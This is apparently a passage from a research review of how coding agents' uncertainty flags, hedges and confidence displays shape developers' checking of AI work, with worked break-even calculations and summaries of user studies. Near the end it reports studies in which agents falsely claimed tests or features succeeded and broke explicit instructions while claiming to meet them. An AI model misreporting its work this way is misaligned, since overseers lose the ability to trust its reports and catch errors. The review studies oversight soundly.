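Let *r* be the flags' recall, the share of wrong items that the agent flags. Let *f* be the share of flagged items that the developer inspects, *u* the share of unflagged items, and *b* the share the developer would inspect if there were no flags. A share *r* of the errors carries a flag, and the developer inspects *f* of those. The other 1 − *r* carry no flag, and the developer inspects *u* of those. The share of errors inspected is therefore *rf* + (1 − *r*)*u*, compared with *b* when there are no flags. As long as the developer inspects flagged items more often than unflagged ones, flags help only if

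*r* > (*b* − *u*) / (*f* − *u*)

If 20 of 100 items are wrong, a developer who inspects half of the items without flags reaches 10 errors. With flags, the developer inspects every flagged item and a tenth of the rest. To match the 10 errors reached without flags, the developer needs flags that mark about 44% of the wrong items, a break-even recall of (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1).

| Recall | Flagged errors inspected | Unflagged errors inspected | Total (of 20) |
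|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 44.4% | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 0.4 | 16.4 |

At 30% recall, every flag could be right and the developer would still inspect fewer errors than with no flags at all.

The recall threshold depends on how many items the developer would have inspected without flags. If flags lead developers to inspect the same 10% of unflagged items, someone who would have inspected 90% of all items needs flags with a recall of 89%, while someone who would have inspected 15% needs a recall of about 6%. Poor flags are therefore a bigger risk for careful reviewers than for hasty ones. If the developer keeps inspecting unflagged items as often as before, the threshold is zero.

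This comparison leaves out effort. Suppose recall is 30% and half of the flags are right, so the agent flags 12 items. The developer inspects those and about nine others, for a total of 21 instead of 50. If they had still inspected 50, starting with the flagged ones, they would have reached about 12 errors instead of 10. The loss at 30% recall comes from stopping early. Flags that are right more often than chance can always improve the order in which someone inspects things, but that person can't tell from them when it is safe to stop.

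Skitka's first experiment allows a rough test using real behaviour, though it measures correct responses instead of inspections. Students with the computer aid responded correctly to about 91% of the events it announced and 59% of the events it missed. Students without it responded correctly to 84% overall. At those rates, the aid had to announce about 78% of events (the break-even recall) for students to do as well with it as without it. It announced 94%. If it had announced only 70%, students who relied on it as heavily would have done worse than those without it, although they might have noticed the misses and relied on it less.

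### How false alarms wear down the response

Precision, the share of flagged items that are wrong, does not appear in the formula, but it matters because people may stop inspecting flagged items once many turn out to be fine. In the example above, if the developer inspects only 70% of flagged items, the break-even recall rises from 44% to 67%. If the developer inspects half of them, the agent would have to flag every error for the flags to do as well as no flags.

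An agent can raise its recall by flagging more lines, but it will usually flag more correct lines too. Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose an agent flags 80% of wrong lines and 10% of correct ones. If 20% of lines are wrong, 67% of the flagged lines are wrong. That share falls to 14% if only 2% of lines are wrong, although the agent is just as good at spotting its mistakes. So as agents make fewer errors, their flags will become less precise unless the agents also get better at telling correct lines from wrong ones.

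*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) studied how people respond to alarms of different precision. In four laboratory experiments, 256 participants used an alarm to help them do a simulated quality-control job while also working on other tasks. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm before responding. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left many unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data first, though this took time from their other task, and they left far fewer alarms unanswered. Making the check take more effort did not change this result, but giving participants an additional task did.

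False alarms seem to do less damage when people can check them, which is fairly good news for coding agents because a developer can usually check a flag. Yet doctors override many drug alerts even though they can often check them against the patient's record. Workload may explain part of the difference between doctors and the laboratory participants, since doctors see alerts in the middle of other work. The laboratory sessions were also short, and the checks were probably much quicker than writing a refund test.

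In their experiments, Manzey and colleagues varied the precision of the alarms by changing how often faults occurred, which also changed how likely it was that the system was fault-free when there was no alarm. That likelihood was 98% when 10% of alarms were true, but only 41% when 90% were true. Participants with the most trustworthy alarms therefore also had the most reason to act when there was no alarm.

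Earlier studies that they review suggest roughly where the response begins to fail. Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowly when 25% were. Bliss and colleagues found that most people answered about the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, answering every alarm is the right decision 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

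If developers treated flags this way, *f* would equal the flags' precision, so the recall an agent needed to break even would depend on that precision. In the example, an agent whose flags were right half the time would need perfect recall. Matching might be less common among people who can check.

Designers can limit the damage by separating strong doubts from weak ones. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an ordinary alarm with a graded one in a simulated chemical plant. Both raised the same number of alerts, but the ordinary alarm showed them all in red, while the graded one used red for probable faults and amber for possible ones.

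People with the graded system trusted it more, complied more with its alarms, and did better at both the alarm task and their other task. When they could check alerts against the data, people with either system made better decisions about alarms. Checking made users of the ordinary system worse at their other task, but it didn't do so for users of the graded system, presumably because they could tell from the grades which alerts were worth checking.

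A coding agent could likewise put a strong flag on the refund calculation and a faint one on a date format. The developer could then skip some faint flags without learning to skip the strong ones. This only works if strong flags are right much more often than faint ones. The researchers built that difference into their alarm system, but an agent has to judge for itself which of its doubts are serious.

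### The same hedge on right and wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested what happens when an AI expresses doubt in the wrong places. The 210 participants, UK adults recruited online, read recorded exchanges from a puzzle game rather than working with an AI themselves. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI picks one and places it on a board the person can't see.

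Participants viewed moves from a recorded game as if they were the person instructing the AI. For each move, they rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece and how confident it sounded. They then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a clearer instruction. Their choices didn't affect the game, so the experiment measured intentions rather than actual checking. The AI had chosen the wrong piece in 64% of the moves.

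People who saw the AI's original messages accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. They accepted 57% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. Readers could compare this description, which expressed no doubt, with the instruction.

Two more groups saw the description with hedges on some moves. For one group, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged every move where the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold, as a real product could. That rule hedged 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. Each cell below gives the acceptance rate among people who saw the same moves without hedges, then the rate in the hedged group.

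| Move | Hedges placed with the answer key | Hedges placed by the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with hedge | 59% → 34%* | 57% → 41% |
| Right, with hedge | none | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, no hedge | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, no hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Hedges placed using the answer key had the effect a designer would want. The model's own hedges had no significant effect on errors, and acceptance fell more than twice as much for hedged right moves as for hedged wrong ones. The researchers did not test the fall for hedged right moves separately, and the drop across all right moves was not significant (*p* = 0.09).

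The gap between how often a group accepted right moves and how often it accepted wrong ones summarises its judgement. The gap was 21.5 points with descriptions alone, 37.3 points with hedges from the answer key, and 10.0 points with the model's own hedges. The difference between 21.5 and 10.0 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model's hedges were better than none.

The model hedged on 42 moves, and 29 of them were wrong, a precision of 69%. Because 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedging on 42 at random would have caught about 27 errors. On these moves, the model's confidence separated right from wrong no better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that hedges carrying almost no information don't help, but not that 69% precision is too low. Reports of the precision of an agent's flags should also give the error rate, since 69% would be excellent in a program where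 5% of lines are wrong.

People might take a missing hedge as a sign that a move is correct. If so, they should accept more unhedged errors when other moves carry hedges. Acceptance of these errors rose slightly with the model's hedges but fell with the accurate ones, so this experiment gives that worry little support.

The same paper helps explain why the model's uncertainty was a poor guide. Vague instructions raised it, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the model's uncertainty hardly changed. The model had moved most of its belief to one of the similar pieces instead of dividing it among them. A coding agent that confuses the date a refund was requested with the date it was paid might be just as sure of the wrong field, and so leave the line unflagged.

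### Whether users can learn to read a miscalibrated agent

A developer who works with one agent for months might learn that when it says "90% sure", it is right about 70% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can make such corrections. Their 200 participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them judge.

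The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores related to its accuracy differently in each. In one group, the AI was usually right when its score was above 50%. That threshold was 75% in the overconfident group and 25% in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
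|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to overconfident and underconfident scores, and did slightly better than the group with standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to adjust to. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of that group failed to get above 60% correct, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Most people evidently start with the belief that higher confidence means a better answer, and many can't give it up.

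The experiment made the AI easy to judge in a way that matters a great deal for agents, because the scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped. Anyone who knew the dividing line could judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, so people only had to learn where it was. Scores that are all too high can still be useful if right answers score higher than wrong ones, but in the puzzle game both got much the same scores, so people had no dividing line to learn.

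Participants also got feedback after every answer and finished in about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it usually is for code. A developer may learn about a refund error weeks after approving the code, or never if nobody finds it.

An older experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* was less encouraging about overconfidence. Groups of 25 people answered 50 questions about capital cities, each time deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up later. After each decision, they learned whether it was right. One group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20, and after that the AI's wording always matched its accuracy. On those later questions, this group made the right decision only 86% of the time. A group that had seen five hesitant right answers instead recovered fully and reached 98%.

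In the dots experiment, the AI was overconfident in the same way throughout, so a single correction worked. In the capitals experiment, the AI began badly and then improved, and people who had seen confident errors went on doubting sound answers or trusting the wrong ones. The groups were small, but the capitals experiment may be closer to working with an agent whose developer updates the model every few months, because each update can make the user's corrections out of date.

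An alternative to retraining users is to correct the system. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, using a model that predicted rain and another that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. They calibrated each model so that, for example, events it gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. In the rain task, 150 people saw 20 predictions each and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each loan before and after seeing the prediction.

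Calibration on its own changed neither people's trust nor how closely their decisions followed the predictions. But there was little for anyone to notice, because the original rain model's probabilities were off by only about nine percentage points on average, and the loan model's by six. Each version of the system also had only 30 or 35 users.

Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated numbers to account for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the setting the researchers used, people would treat 90% as roughly 79%, so the system displayed something close to 90% when the calibrated probability was 79%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the adjusted predictions significantly more closely than those that were only calibrated,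 but trust ratings again stayed the same.

Following a prediction more closely helps only when the prediction is good, and it means relying on the prediction instead of checking it. Participants could not investigate the weather themselves. An agent that displayed 90% when its actual estimate was 79% would also mislead any developer who used the figure to calculate whether a refund test was worth the time.

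### How well agents know their own errors

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models in 2023 and found that only 5% of answers included any expression of confidence or doubt unless the prompt asked for one. When the prompt did ask, 47% of the answers that sounded certain were wrong. Those models are long out of date. Getting a model to express doubt about the parts of its work that are likely to be wrong, especially over a long task, is now harder than getting it to express doubt at all.

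*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' uncertainty predicted which tasks they had failed. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, acted as customer-service agents in simulated conversations. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One column uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and the other uses the confidence it stated when asked.

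| Agent and type of task | Tasks completed | Word probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecoms | 52% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecoms | 97% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

By comparison, the models in the question-answering experiments by Steyvers and colleagues scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Self-assessment seems to be harder on a long task because the agent has to judge a chain of steps, some of which depended on information from a customer or a database. In the telecoms tasks, uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed conversations than of successful ones, so an agent could become more confident as it went wrong. Newer models may do better, but neither of these agents could have reliably flagged which conversations a supervisor should review.

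Even an accurate confidence score for a whole task would not show the developer which part of the billing change to read. The agent would have to say which parts it is unsure about, and researchers can seldom measure how well agents do this. Oh and colleagues looked at 44 tests of agents and found only four that marked each turn as right or wrong.

The puzzle study can help connect these scores to the break-even point. Its three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.55 and 0.66 at telling their own right and wrong moves apart. Flagging the more uncertain half of the moves would have caught 57% to 68% of the errors, but also flagged 41% to 48% of the right moves.

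In a set of 100 items with 20 errors, an agent at the middle of those ranges would flag about 12 of the errors and 36 correct items, so roughly one flag in four would mark an actual error. A developer who inspects every flagged item and a tenth of the others would inspect about 13 of the errors, compared with 10 without flags, for slightly more work. If false alarms lead the developer to inspect only 70% of flagged items, the total drops to about nine, which is slightly worse than having no flags.

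An agent's plain statements about its progress can mislead in the same way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.6% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, it said that a feature worked or that an upload or test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often while reporting that it had met the requirement.

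That 22.6% is a share of episodes, not of sessions, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. It also includes only the false reports that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. A developer who believes a false report may never object to it, and a caveat would have been most useful in those cases. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports, which is a more direct estimate of how often agents misreport.

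Tang and colleagues found that objections of all kinds became rarer over time, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. They suggest that training rewards working code more readily than honest reporting because code is easier to test. But the growth may partly reflect a change in the mix of agents. Later sessions came more often from command-line agents, which misreported in a larger share of episodes than agents built into code editors. Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

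Xu and colleagues found that agents can usually describe the state of their work correctly when asked, so they seem better at recalling what they did than at judging whether it worked. An agent only has to check the record of its steps to report that it never issued a test refund, but to give a confidence score it must estimate its chance of being wrong. Its caveats about untested behaviour can therefore be true even when its confidence is a poor guide. People can still tire of these caveats, because most untested code may be fine. An agent that knows it skipped a refund test could often run the test and limit its caveats to what it couldn't test.

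## Wording, level of detail and placement of uncertainty displays

An agent that is unsure about part of a billing change could give one score for the whole change, score each step of its reasoning, or shade the words it is unsure about. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these displays and logged what people did to check. The more detailed displays did not lead people to check more, and one led them to check less.

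### Scores for answers, steps and words

The experiment was similar to Kim and colleagues' medical study. Its 192 participants, most of them graduates, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. They saw an answer to each question from the language model GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of the eight. They could click on links in the answer or use a Google search panel on the same page.

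The researchers divided participants equally into four groups, which all saw the same answers. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a red bar that showed how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. The "step scores" group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The "word shading" group saw improbable words shaded in red, with a darker shade for less probable words.

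| | No display | Whole-answer score | Step scores | Word shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked on a link | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8%* | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7%* | no significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
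| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no display.

Word shading made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy did not improve. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting improbable words instead lowered acceptance. Shading may have raised agreement because most words in a fluent answer are probable, so an answer with a few red words can look largely sound. Bo and colleagues' participants answered each question themselves before they saw the advice, which may have made them more willing to reject it.

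None of the displays improved accuracy. The questions may have been too hard, since one participant who reported verifying answers carefully got only half of them right. The scores may also have been unreliable, because the researchers did not select answers based on the quality of their scores, and they warn that models are often overconfident.

The displays also differed in how their uncertainty estimates were produced. The researchers prompted the model for the whole-answer and step scores, then adjusted the step scores, but they based the shading on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. These methods can give very different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on hard multiple-choice questions, models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their word probabilities implied.

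Villavicencio and colleagues looked for obvious conflicts between the displays, and they argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. Using a different method for each level makes the displays realistic, but it also makes it unclear whether people responded to the level of detail, the source of the scores or the diagram.

### Why people clicked on fewer links

Link clicks may have fallen because step scores helped people skip checks they didn't need, or because people trusted the scores too much to look at the sources. Comparing right and wrong answers helps distinguish these explanations.

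| | Clicked a link, AI right | Clicked a link, AI wrong | Searched, AI right | Searched, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 47.5% | 66.7% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Whole-answer score | 39.3% | 85.1% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| Step scores | 20.2% | 36.6% | 14.8% | 31.6% |
| Word shading | 37.6% | 60.8% | 35.4% | 37.2% |

These figures come from a table in the paper, and some of them conflict with its text. For the group with step scores, the text gives link-click rates of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Those rates average about 16%, but the text gives an overall rate of 31.8%. The table's rates average 28%, which is much closer to that overall rate. However, the table's margin of error for the 85.1% figure extends to 103%, and a share of questions can't exceed 100%.

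Link clicks fell sharply in both the text and the table. The fall in searches is less certain, because the text gives a fall from 34.2% to 24.7%, but averaging the rates in the table gives a fall from 27.5% to 23.2%.

Some of the results suggest that people with step scores checked more efficiently. They clicked on fewer links, but they were not noticeably less accurate and did not agree with the AI more often. They were also less confident in their own answers, which we would not expect if the scores had made them trust the AI too much. Their checks were slightly better targeted, since they clicked 1.8 times as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, compared with 1.4 times for people with no display.

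But clicks fell about as much on wrong answers (30 points) as on right ones (27 points), so the scores do not seem to have helped people choose which checks to skip. People with step scores were not significantly faster either, so skipping links did not clearly save them time. They said more often that they had relied on the AI (74.3%, compared with 67.5%). In the final survey, 12 of them said they had not verified answers, compared with 5 people who saw whole-answer scores and 4 who saw word shading. They typically said that they trusted the AI or that its summary seemed complete.

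The most likely explanation is that people read the diagram instead of the sources. This did little harm in the experiment, perhaps because the sources rarely settled the question. People with no display clicked on links for two-thirds of the wrong answers and still accepted about half of those answers. A developer who studied a diagram of the agent's reasoning instead of running a refund test could lose much more, because the test is better evidence.

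### Highlighting doubtful code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first controlled test of uncertainty highlighting in AI-written code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company had up to ten minutes to correct each of three short Python programs. The programs came from Codex, an early code-writing model that shares its name with OpenAI's current agent.

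Each programmer worked on three programs, one of them without highlighting. In another, the tool highlighted tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) that the model had given a low probability. In the remaining program, it highlighted tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. To identify these, the researchers had asked nine other people to correct the same code, six per program, and chose the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

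| | No highlighting | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlighting, but that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.066). They added significantly less code with likely edits highlighted than with no highlighting. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than no highlighting on any measure.

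Highlighting likely edits also focused people's editing. They changed 65% of those tokens when the tool highlighted them, compared with 47% of the same tokens when it didn't. They changed 26% of improbable tokens when these were highlighted and 23% when they weren't.

A short example shows why an improbable token may not be an error. Suppose the billing system stores refunds as positive numbers, and the agent writes this function:

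```python
def amount_due(charges, refunds):
    balance = sum(charges)
    return balance + sum(refunds)
```

Suppose an agent names a variable `balance` and mistakenly uses a plus sign that adds refunds to a customer's bill. The model might have given `balance` a probability of only 20%, because `total`, `subtotal` or `amount` would have worked too. It might have given the plus sign a probability of 90%, because adding two sums is so common in code. A tool that highlighted improbable tokens would then mark the harmless name and miss the error.

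In the experiment, the tool similarly highlighted correct uses of basic Python words such as `if` and `return`, but not `end`, which the model had used as if it were part of Python.

This may explain why improbable figures were a useful signal in the SUV search tool that Spatharioti and colleagues tested. The tool highlighted only measurements. A car has only one correct cargo volume, so a model that divides its probability among several volumes is probably unsure of the fact, whereas a model choosing a variable name may divide its probability only because several names would be good.

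The highlights of likely edits were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A real product would have to predict edits to new code. It could learn from records of what programmers change, as the researchers suggest, but those records include only the errors that programmers noticed. If programmers regularly overlook a kind of refund error, the tool would learn not to highlight it.

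One of the programs also needed extra code to handle an unusual input, and highlighting could not mark code that was missing. The extra code was left out by three of the nine people who saw likely edits highlighted, three of the ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted, and two of the 11 who saw no highlighting. The highlighting did not clearly make this mistake more common, but several programmers said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. The researchers suggest putting a note in the margin where something may be missing, though they did not test this.

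Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a current coding agent. Today's agents can change many files at once, and the developer reviews those changes instead of finishing a short function. The time savings may not carry over, but the finding about improbable tokens probably still applies, because a variable can still have many acceptable names.

### Explaining what might be wrong

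Even programmers who saw likely edits highlighted did not always know what to do about them; one could not tell whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a later coding assistant that addresses this problem. It highlights doubtful choices, lists the model's alternatives and explains how each would change the program. A second model rates how much each alternative matters, so the assistant can ignore variable names and highlight an insecure way of storing passwords.

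Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, used HiLDe for two tasks and an ordinary assistant for two others. The ordinary assistant could offer up to five complete versions of the code but did not explain how they differed. The researchers chose tasks likely to produce security flaws, but did not tell participants to focus on security.

Participants left an average of 2.67 security flaws in their code with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a significant reduction of 31%. They took about 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 with the ordinary assistant. Participants deliberately fixed a flaw on 42 logged occasions, 71% of them with HiLDe, which suggests that the extra time was not just due to confusion.

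HiLDe did not help when the right option was missing or hard to recognise. In one task, the program had to check that a file was inside a permitted folder. Many HiLDe users chose an alternative that blocked one way around the check, but none blocked a second way, which used symbolic links (files that point to other files). The only person who fixed the whole problem was using the ordinary assistant and had consulted outside documentation.

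*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to long written answers. It highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, and statements that seem to conflict. A list beside the answer ranks these doubts by how much they need checking. When a user selects one, U-Lens explains what might be wrong, what evidence would help, and whether to search the web, ask another model or leave the question open. For a sentence naming the law firm and city where someone worked early in their career, it might suggest checking each detail separately.

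Eighteen people used U-Lens on one answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, using the same scoring method that U-Lens applied to words, sentences and passages. A small model wrote the answers, which were biographies or explanations of historical events or scientific ideas, and all of them contained errors. Participants had to imagine preparing the text for a teammate, choose five items to check, and write a note about what they had found.

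| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes* |
| Checks spent on sound items (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13* |
| Correct judgements about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference.

U-Lens helped people most in choosing what to check. With U-Lens, nearly all their checks were of items with errors, while with sentence labels, about a third were of items without errors. People also judged the checked items correctly somewhat more often with U-Lens, but that difference was not significant.

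The accuracy figures understate the benefit, because recognising a real error is more useful than confirming a sound item. With U-Lens, people were right 72.5% of the time, or in about 3.6 of five checks on average. At most 0.13 of those correct judgements concerned sound items, so each person recognised about 3.5 real errors on average. With sentence labels, people made about 3.1 correct judgements on average, so they recognised at most about 3.1 real errors.

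These averages need some caution because the researchers may have left out two of the 18 participants without saying so. An average of 0.13 mistaken checks is possible with 16 people, if two of them made one each, but no whole number of checks among 18 people gives that average. Other results from the logs also fit 16 people better.

Participants followed U-Lens's main recommendation in fewer than half of their checks (43 of 90). Some used it mainly to work out what to ask a search engine or another model. Thirteen said it drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct.

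However, U-Lens discouraged some people from reading the rest of the answer. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six worried that the highlights fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention. The experiment did not measure how many unmarked errors people missed, so it can't show whether better-chosen checks made up for those misses. It also required everyone to make five checks, so it can't show whether U-Lens would lead people to check when they otherwise wouldn't.

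### Words, numbers and colour

A developer can use a percentage to decide whether a refund test is worth running, but "this might be wrong" is too vague for that. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), people often find words more natural, while numbers are usually more precise and less ambiguous. The paper suggests that systems could eventually adapt their hedges to how each user interprets words such as "likely".

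People can still disagree about what a number measures. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed a very confident AI had already checked the answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A developer who read "90% confident" this way might skip the refund test, thinking the agent had already run it.

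Most of the eight people interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But nearly all the programmers who tried code highlighting rejected exact percentages, and several liked darker shading for greater doubt. The programmers were reading code under time pressure, while the people interviewed were considering a single medical answer, so each group may have preferred what suited its task.

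The same researchers then compared formats in an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw a screenshot of one question and answer. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a small label, a percentage, a separate chat bubble, or a sentence about how far sources agreed. People rated answers with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those with low confidence (3.77 vs. 3.62 out of 5), and the format made no significant difference to these ratings. They trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels than with percentages, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

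This is strong evidence that format has little effect on first impressions, but it doesn't show whether format affects checking, because participants could only look at a screenshot. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the display had shown high confidence.

Kim and colleagues' direct comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges did not settle which works better. Confident wording carries a clearer risk, since earlier studies cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that it raised people's trust even in wrong answers.

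Colour helps only if people know what it means. *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts that support an answer, which draws attention to apparent evidence rather than to doubt. Highlights can therefore make a wrong answer look well supported. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a second model rate each highlight and proposed making the less certain ones fainter. Low ratings were more common in wrong answers (13.8%) than in right ones (6.0%), but 73% of highlights in wrong answers received a high rating, so most would not have been faded.

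Colour can also affect trust in ways that are hard to interpret. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of displaying how factual an answer was, and all of them raised people's trust in the model. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. The displays may have corrected both groups, but people who give extreme ratings often give more moderate ones when asked again, even if nothing has changed.

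There is less evidence on placement. In the screenshot experiment, moving the confidence rating from a small label into a more prominent chat bubble gave people a slightly worse impression of the chatbot but did not significantly change how accurate they thought the answer was. U-Lens places its ranked list beside the text, but the researchers did not test the list separately from the explanations. None of these studies shows whether developers would be more likely to test refunds if a caveat appeared beside the refund code instead of at the end of the agent's report.

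### Which design choices have support

The evidence is better on what to mark and explain than on how to word or colour it.

| Design choice | Main result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight likely edits instead of improbable tokens | Faster work and more focused edits, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues | Moderate: a controlled test with 30 programmers, but with nearly ideal highlights |
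| Mark single figures that users can quickly recheck | More follow-up questions and better choices of SUV | Moderate: direct records of checking, but rechecking was unusually easy |
| Explain doubts in a long answer and rank them | Fewer wasted checks, according to Mei and colleagues | Limited: 18 people who had to check, and several features tested together |
| Offer explained alternatives in code | Fewer security flaws, according to Anaya González and colleagues | Limited: 18 people, mostly students, and several features tested together |
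| Score each step of the reasoning | Fewer link clicks and no gain in accuracy, according to Villavicencio and colleagues | Moderate evidence against using it to encourage checking |
| Choose labels or percentages | Little difference in how accurate people thought answers were | Strong for first impressions, none for checking |
| Use first-person instead of impersonal hedges | No significant difference in accuracy when compared directly | Weak support for either wording |

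For the billing change, these results favour a caveat in which the agent points to the refund calculation and explains that it may add refunds instead of subtracting them. The agent can write this caveat only if it suspects that error.

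## What developers do with the work of coding agents

Even if an agent suspects the refund error and writes a good caveat, nobody knows how often developers would act on it. There seems to be no published experiment that varied an agent's own caveats about finished code and measured how well people reviewed the code. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, write that existing studies of how people oversee AI-written changes "do not test what information would help a reviewer". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also leaves this question to future research.

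Estes and colleagues plan a closely related experiment. Some reviewers will see only the changed code, some will also see the full record of the agent's steps, and some will see a short summary drawn from that record. The summary would list the checks the agent ran after its last edit and state whether the agent wrote them. The main measure will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.

Apart from the experiments on highlighting doubtful code, the closest completed studies are about security warnings. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords. In three of the four groups, an assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated and insecure method. Of the developers who received a warning about insecure AI suggestions, 32% still accepted weak code,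 often confident that it was secure. This figure alone doesn't show how much the warning helped, since some developers would have rejected the suggestion without one. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), most developers who saw a security warning still accepted the code.

The rest of the evidence is about how people check finished code when the agent expresses no doubt, which is the behavior a caveat would have to change.

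### Six tasks with a coding agent

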